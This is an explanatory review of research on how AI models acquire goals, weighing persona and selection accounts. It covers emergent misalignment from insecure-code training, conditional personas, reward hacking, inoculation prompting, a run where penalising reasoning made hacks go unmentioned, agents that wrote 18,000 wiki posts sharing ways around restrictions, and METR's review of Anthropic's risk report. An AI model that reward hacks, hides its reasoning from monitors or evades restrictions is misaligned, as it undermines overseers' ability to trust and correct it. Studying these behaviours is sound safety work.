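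All four models then went through the same post-training, in which they imitated 2.15 million conversations and learned from 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the covered questions, and the one trained with the good documents did so 9% of the time. Post-training narrowed the gap between them from 36 percentage points to 25, so about 70% of the effect remained.

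After post-training, the effect of the bad documents reversed, and the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned more about bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm lasted through post-training.

The persona account predicts the main result, since stories about trustworthy AI should make a trustworthy assistant more likely, but it doesn't clearly predict the reversal. The selection account is also compatible with the main result. Nothing in this post-training rewarded misaligned choices, and without a difference in reward, the starting odds should persist.

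RL with a grader that slightly favours the misaligned action would help to tell the accounts apart. The good documents lowered the odds of a misaligned choice about eightfold. In the simple model of RL, a 10% advantage per round for the misaligned action would cancel that reduction in about 22 rounds. If the reduction lasted for hundreds of rounds, the model's character would be resisting the reward in a way that selection alone can't explain.

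Nobody has published that experiment. The study used no RL with verifiable rewards, and because each pretraining run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, the team trained only one model per condition. The models were also too weak to work as agents, so the test measured which action they would pick in hypothetical scenarios.

### Insecure code and misconduct elsewhere

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models, including GPT-4o, to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This spread of bad behavior from a narrow task to unrelated ones is called *emergent misalignment*.

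Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models trained to give secure code in reply to the same requests didn't become misaligned. Models trained on the same insecure code also showed no misalignment on the usual tests if the users in the training data had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Because the insecure code was identical, the difference had to come from what writing it unasked implied about the writer.

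The persona account predicts this, at least if we expect the model to treat unrequested insecure code as a sign of malice. The selection account makes no direct prediction, because the models learned by imitation and received no reward.

Training on a few harmless facts about a person can also be enough to make a model identify as that person. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 question-and-answer pairs that match Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. Each of the 90 answers was harmless in itself, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. When asked its name in the format of those pairs, the model answered Hitler 31% of the time.

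Other results are harder to explain. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) trained models to express odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and these models became somewhat misaligned too. Tan and colleagues propose that the model perceives malice in such answers anyway. That may be true, but one could equally have predicted that the model would become eccentric but likeable.

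The starting model seems to influence how the misconduct spreads. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a network's internal activity as it read the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. They could use this activity to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. This is roughly what we would expect under the persona account, in which fine-tuning brings out tendencies the model already had.

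Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on stories about good AI didn't protect models from emergent misalignment. The strict Bayesian version of the persona account predicts this result, though it looks like evidence against the account. Three examples that each favour a bad character by two to one would cancel an eightfold increase in the starting odds of a good one, and fine-tuning sets contain thousands of examples.

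### Characters that appear on cue

Diluting a few bad examples with many good ones may not remove the misalignment they cause. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, such as how to make money quickly, less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when it was instructed to put its answer into a Python code template.

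Training on good examples afterwards worked better but did not remove all the misalignment. The team took models that had learned only from insecure code and trained them on 10,000 helpful conversations. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers then fell to nearly zero on the standard questions. With the code template, it fell to 0.41%, about ten times the rate without the template.

Even the control experiment with legitimate requests looks different in this light. Seven GPT-4.1 models trained on such requests did well on the standard questions, as in the original study. When a question came with a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of their answers were misaligned. (For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.)

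Dubiński and colleagues conclude that models can learn *conditional personas*, which appear only when something in the prompt resembles the training data. This complicates the persona account by making it less clear which character's goals we should attribute to the system. If the format of a question determines which character answers, part of the explanation for the system's behavior lies in the mechanism that switches between characters, which Marks and colleagues call a router.

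These answers also may not reflect a model's goals. A model that answers "unlimited power" when asked for its one wish may still do nothing to gain power when it has tools and an opportunity. Conversely, an agent with a long-term plan would have good reason to give a pleasant answer.

### When rewards teach the bad behaviour

Training a model to imitate bad examples can show what those examples suggest about a character, but not what happens when the model finds bad behaviour itself because that behaviour is rewarded. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the second case in 2025, using the kind of RL that the company uses to train its own models. Their models learned *reward hacking*, which means earning reward through a flaw in the grader without doing the task properly, and then misbehaved in other ways too.

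According to Dubiński and colleagues, these models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, and the grader saw only the answer. Later training on human feedback left some misalignment that appeared only in certain contexts. Training on helpful conversations had a similar effect on the models that had been trained on insecure code.

The selection account predicts the hacking, because hacking earned reward, but it predicts the wider misconduct only if both come from a motive that also earned reward. For example, a model motivated by high scores might lie to an overseer who could lower them, but it would have no reason to insult a user when no score was at stake. The persona account better explains the spread from hacking to other misconduct, because people who cheat on tests are more likely than others to cheat elsewhere. However, it doesn't explain why the model began to hack.

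The two accounts may therefore describe different parts of one process, in which reward determines which behavior the model repeats and pretraining determines what else it learns along with that behavior. In support of this division, Tan and colleagues found emergent misalignment in models that had only imitated examples of reward hacking, so reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment without any reward.

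An informative test of a model that has learned to hack would be to give it chances to do harm that would lower its score. A malicious character would sometimes do the harm anyway, while an agent that wanted only reward never would. Sorting existing cases of misconduct by whether they could have raised a score would be an easier but weaker version of the same test.

The length of training also matters, because small advantages take a long time to show. Suppose there are again 100 honest attempts for every dishonest one, but the dishonest ones succeed only 1% more often. After 100 rounds, honest attempts still outnumber dishonest ones 37 to one, and the two become equally common only after about 460 rounds. An experiment that stopped after 100 rounds could easily miss the trend, and most experiments on goals are far shorter than the training of a leading agent.

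### The same behaviour under a different instruction

If the spread of misconduct depends on what the behaviour implies about a character, changing that implication should change how far the misconduct spreads, even if the behaviour stays the same. *Inoculation prompting* changes the implication by adding a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. Developers remove the request before testing or releasing the model.

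A small calculation shows why this might work. Suppose a malicious programmer writes insecure code in half of their answers to ordinary requests, and a careless but well-meaning one does so in 5%. Each insecure answer to an ordinary request then multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by ten. If the user asks for insecure code, both programmers supply it nearly every time, so the answer is almost no evidence of malice.

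Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this with reward hacking. They trained Qwen-2-7B, a small base model, on programming problems in which every example solution cheated by passing only the one visible test. For some of the models, the training prompts included an instruction to write code that works only on that test. When later prompted without the instruction, those models cheated less and wrote more correct programs than models trained on the same solutions without it.

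With two of the four instructions tried, the trained model wrote more correct programs than before training, although it had never seen a correct solution. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned from the examples to use proper syntax and follow instructions. Instructions on unrelated matters did much worse, so the benefit didn't come just from using different prompts in training and testing. Each result is an average over five training runs.

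Tan and colleagues used the method against emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1. Putting the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example greatly reduced misaligned answers from models trained on insecure code, reward hacking or odd tastes. The models trained on insecure code still wrote it when the sentence was absent, but they no longer became generally malicious. A control instruction that described the assistant as a code-writing model, without mentioning flaws, did not reduce misaligned answers.

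Inoculation also works where no question of character arises, so we can't conclude that these experiments separate the effect of a behaviour from the effect of the character it implies. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers in capitalised Spanish. When the training included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambience went with a high rating. An instruction to rate such reviews higher kept the model from learning most of this false rule.

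Tan and colleagues suggest a more general explanation, that training changes a model less when the prompt already makes the example unsurprising. This could explain the results for Spanish, restaurant reviews and malice. It also fits Wichers and colleagues' finding that instructions which produced the bad behaviour more strongly before training usually worked better as inoculations, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases.

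There were exceptions. A single example of reward hacking in the prompt didn't make Mixtral hack before training, yet it worked well as an inoculation. Three instructions that made Gemma 2B very ready to agree with a user's wrong answers worked badly as inoculations. Wording could also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

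One experiment connects the general explanation to characters. Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers with only the instruction "You are Bob." This instruction worked about as well as one to speak Spanish, although it doesn't mention a language. So a model can use what it has learned about a character to account for an example. The method worked less well with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals.

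### Inoculation when the reward is the same

Neither inoculation paper used RL, but MacDiarmid and colleagues tested inoculation directly in Anthropic's RL setting and found that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment. The prompt either presented hacking as acceptable or didn't, and the models could earn reward by hacking in both cases. The selection account can't explain this result if it holds that only the amount of reward matters.

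The framework of Mallen and Shlegeris can explain this outcome. An agent might hack because its instructions permit it or because it will do anything for a high score, and both motives earn the same reward. Permission to hack makes the first motive much easier to learn. Since the reward is the same, the character the model already knows best determines which motive it learns, so both accounts predict the outcome.

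To tell these accounts apart, developers could include training tasks where the prompt forbids hacking but a faulty grader still rewards it. The selection account predicts that the model would gradually learn to ignore the prohibition, at a speed that depends on how much extra reward hacking earns. If an obedient character persisted despite the lost reward, that would be strong evidence for inheritance. If it didn't persist, developers could then check whether the model had also become dishonest elsewhere.

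Inoculation can also produce a model that adopts the trained character only when the prompt contains a cue. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training on Hitler's biography with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without that instruction, seven of the ten resulting models gave their name as Hitler in 1% of answers or fewer. With it, the successfully inoculated models did so in nearly 100% of answers, compared with 31% after the original training. Some of them also claimed to be Hitler when instructed never to adopt an unexpected character.

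Models trained on their own answers, as in RL, seem less prone to this. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. With that instruction in place, 21.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned after training on another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% after training on its own. The model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers under a harmless variation of the instruction. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so it isn't a reliable safeguard.

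### Attention to grading in frontier models

Outsiders can't change one part of the leading agents' training and rerun it, so most evidence about these agents comes from what developers disclose and what the agents do in public. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's model tried to game its grading in rare cases during training, but didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to. So an agent that tries to game its grading in some tasks needn't work against its developers in general.

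Public incidents are harder to interpret. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes agents, apparently OpenAI's, that were supposed to look up information online without writing anything. In June 2026 they found a way to write on an obscure German wiki and left about 18,000 posts, exchanging answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident.

The agents may have wanted a high score, wanted to complete the task for its own sake, or acted like colleagues who help one another and don't take rules very seriously. Turner's test for a reward optimizer would help distinguish these explanations, but the posts on the wiki don't record an agent choosing between the reward and the finished task.

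More RL doesn't necessarily lead to more cheating. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The selection account would explain this by better graders, and the persona account by examples of better conduct. The models may also have become better at recognising tests. To measure how much each factor contributes, researchers could compare models trained with the same graders but different examples, using tasks the models can't tell from ordinary work.

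In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team attributes Gemini's safety properties to the imitation stage of post-training. The team's tests included a programming task in which the model has to speed up an algorithm and may try to cheat the script that times it. If the same holds for other developers' models, the example answers that a model imitates before RL strongly influence its conduct, though a much longer period of RL might still override that influence.

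### Why a model's own account can mislead

A model's written reasoning can reveal its motives. If it writes that it will hard-code the expected answer because the grader won't notice, it is clearly paying attention to the grader. But training can change what the model writes without changing what it does.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an accidental demonstration of this. In a small training run that wasn't part of any released model, a penalty for reward hacking mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

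If the number of hacks grew in line with those signs, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement. In a comparable run where the grader no longer received the reasoning, mentions of hacking were about as common at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

The selection account predicts this result directly. Training penalised mentions of hacking, so they declined, while the hacking continued because it still earned reward. The persona account can describe the change as a shift from an open cheat to a secretive one, but it would also predict that the model becomes secretive about other things. If the model withheld information only where graders had penalised disclosing it, the secrecy would be better described as a local habit than a character trait.

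Questionnaires have the same weakness, since developers train models extensively on how to answer questions about themselves. A model that denies wanting reward may have learned that this is the right answer. Observing the model in situations where doing the task would not earn the most reward gives better evidence, provided the model doesn't know it is being tested.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

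Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes *pervasive* misalignment, which affects a model's conduct generally, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only in some situations. Anthropic judges it very unlikely that its models have severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. For the context-dependent kind, it claims instead that the expected harm is low. Treating the two differently is sensible given the experiments with code templates, in which models scored nearly perfectly on standard questions but often misbehaved elsewhere.

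Anthropic's Risk Report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

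METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. It thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. METR describes its review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions didn't change.

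So the most reassuring part of the argument is about the models' capabilities and gives little evidence about their goals. It becomes less reassuring as models improve, and Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale.
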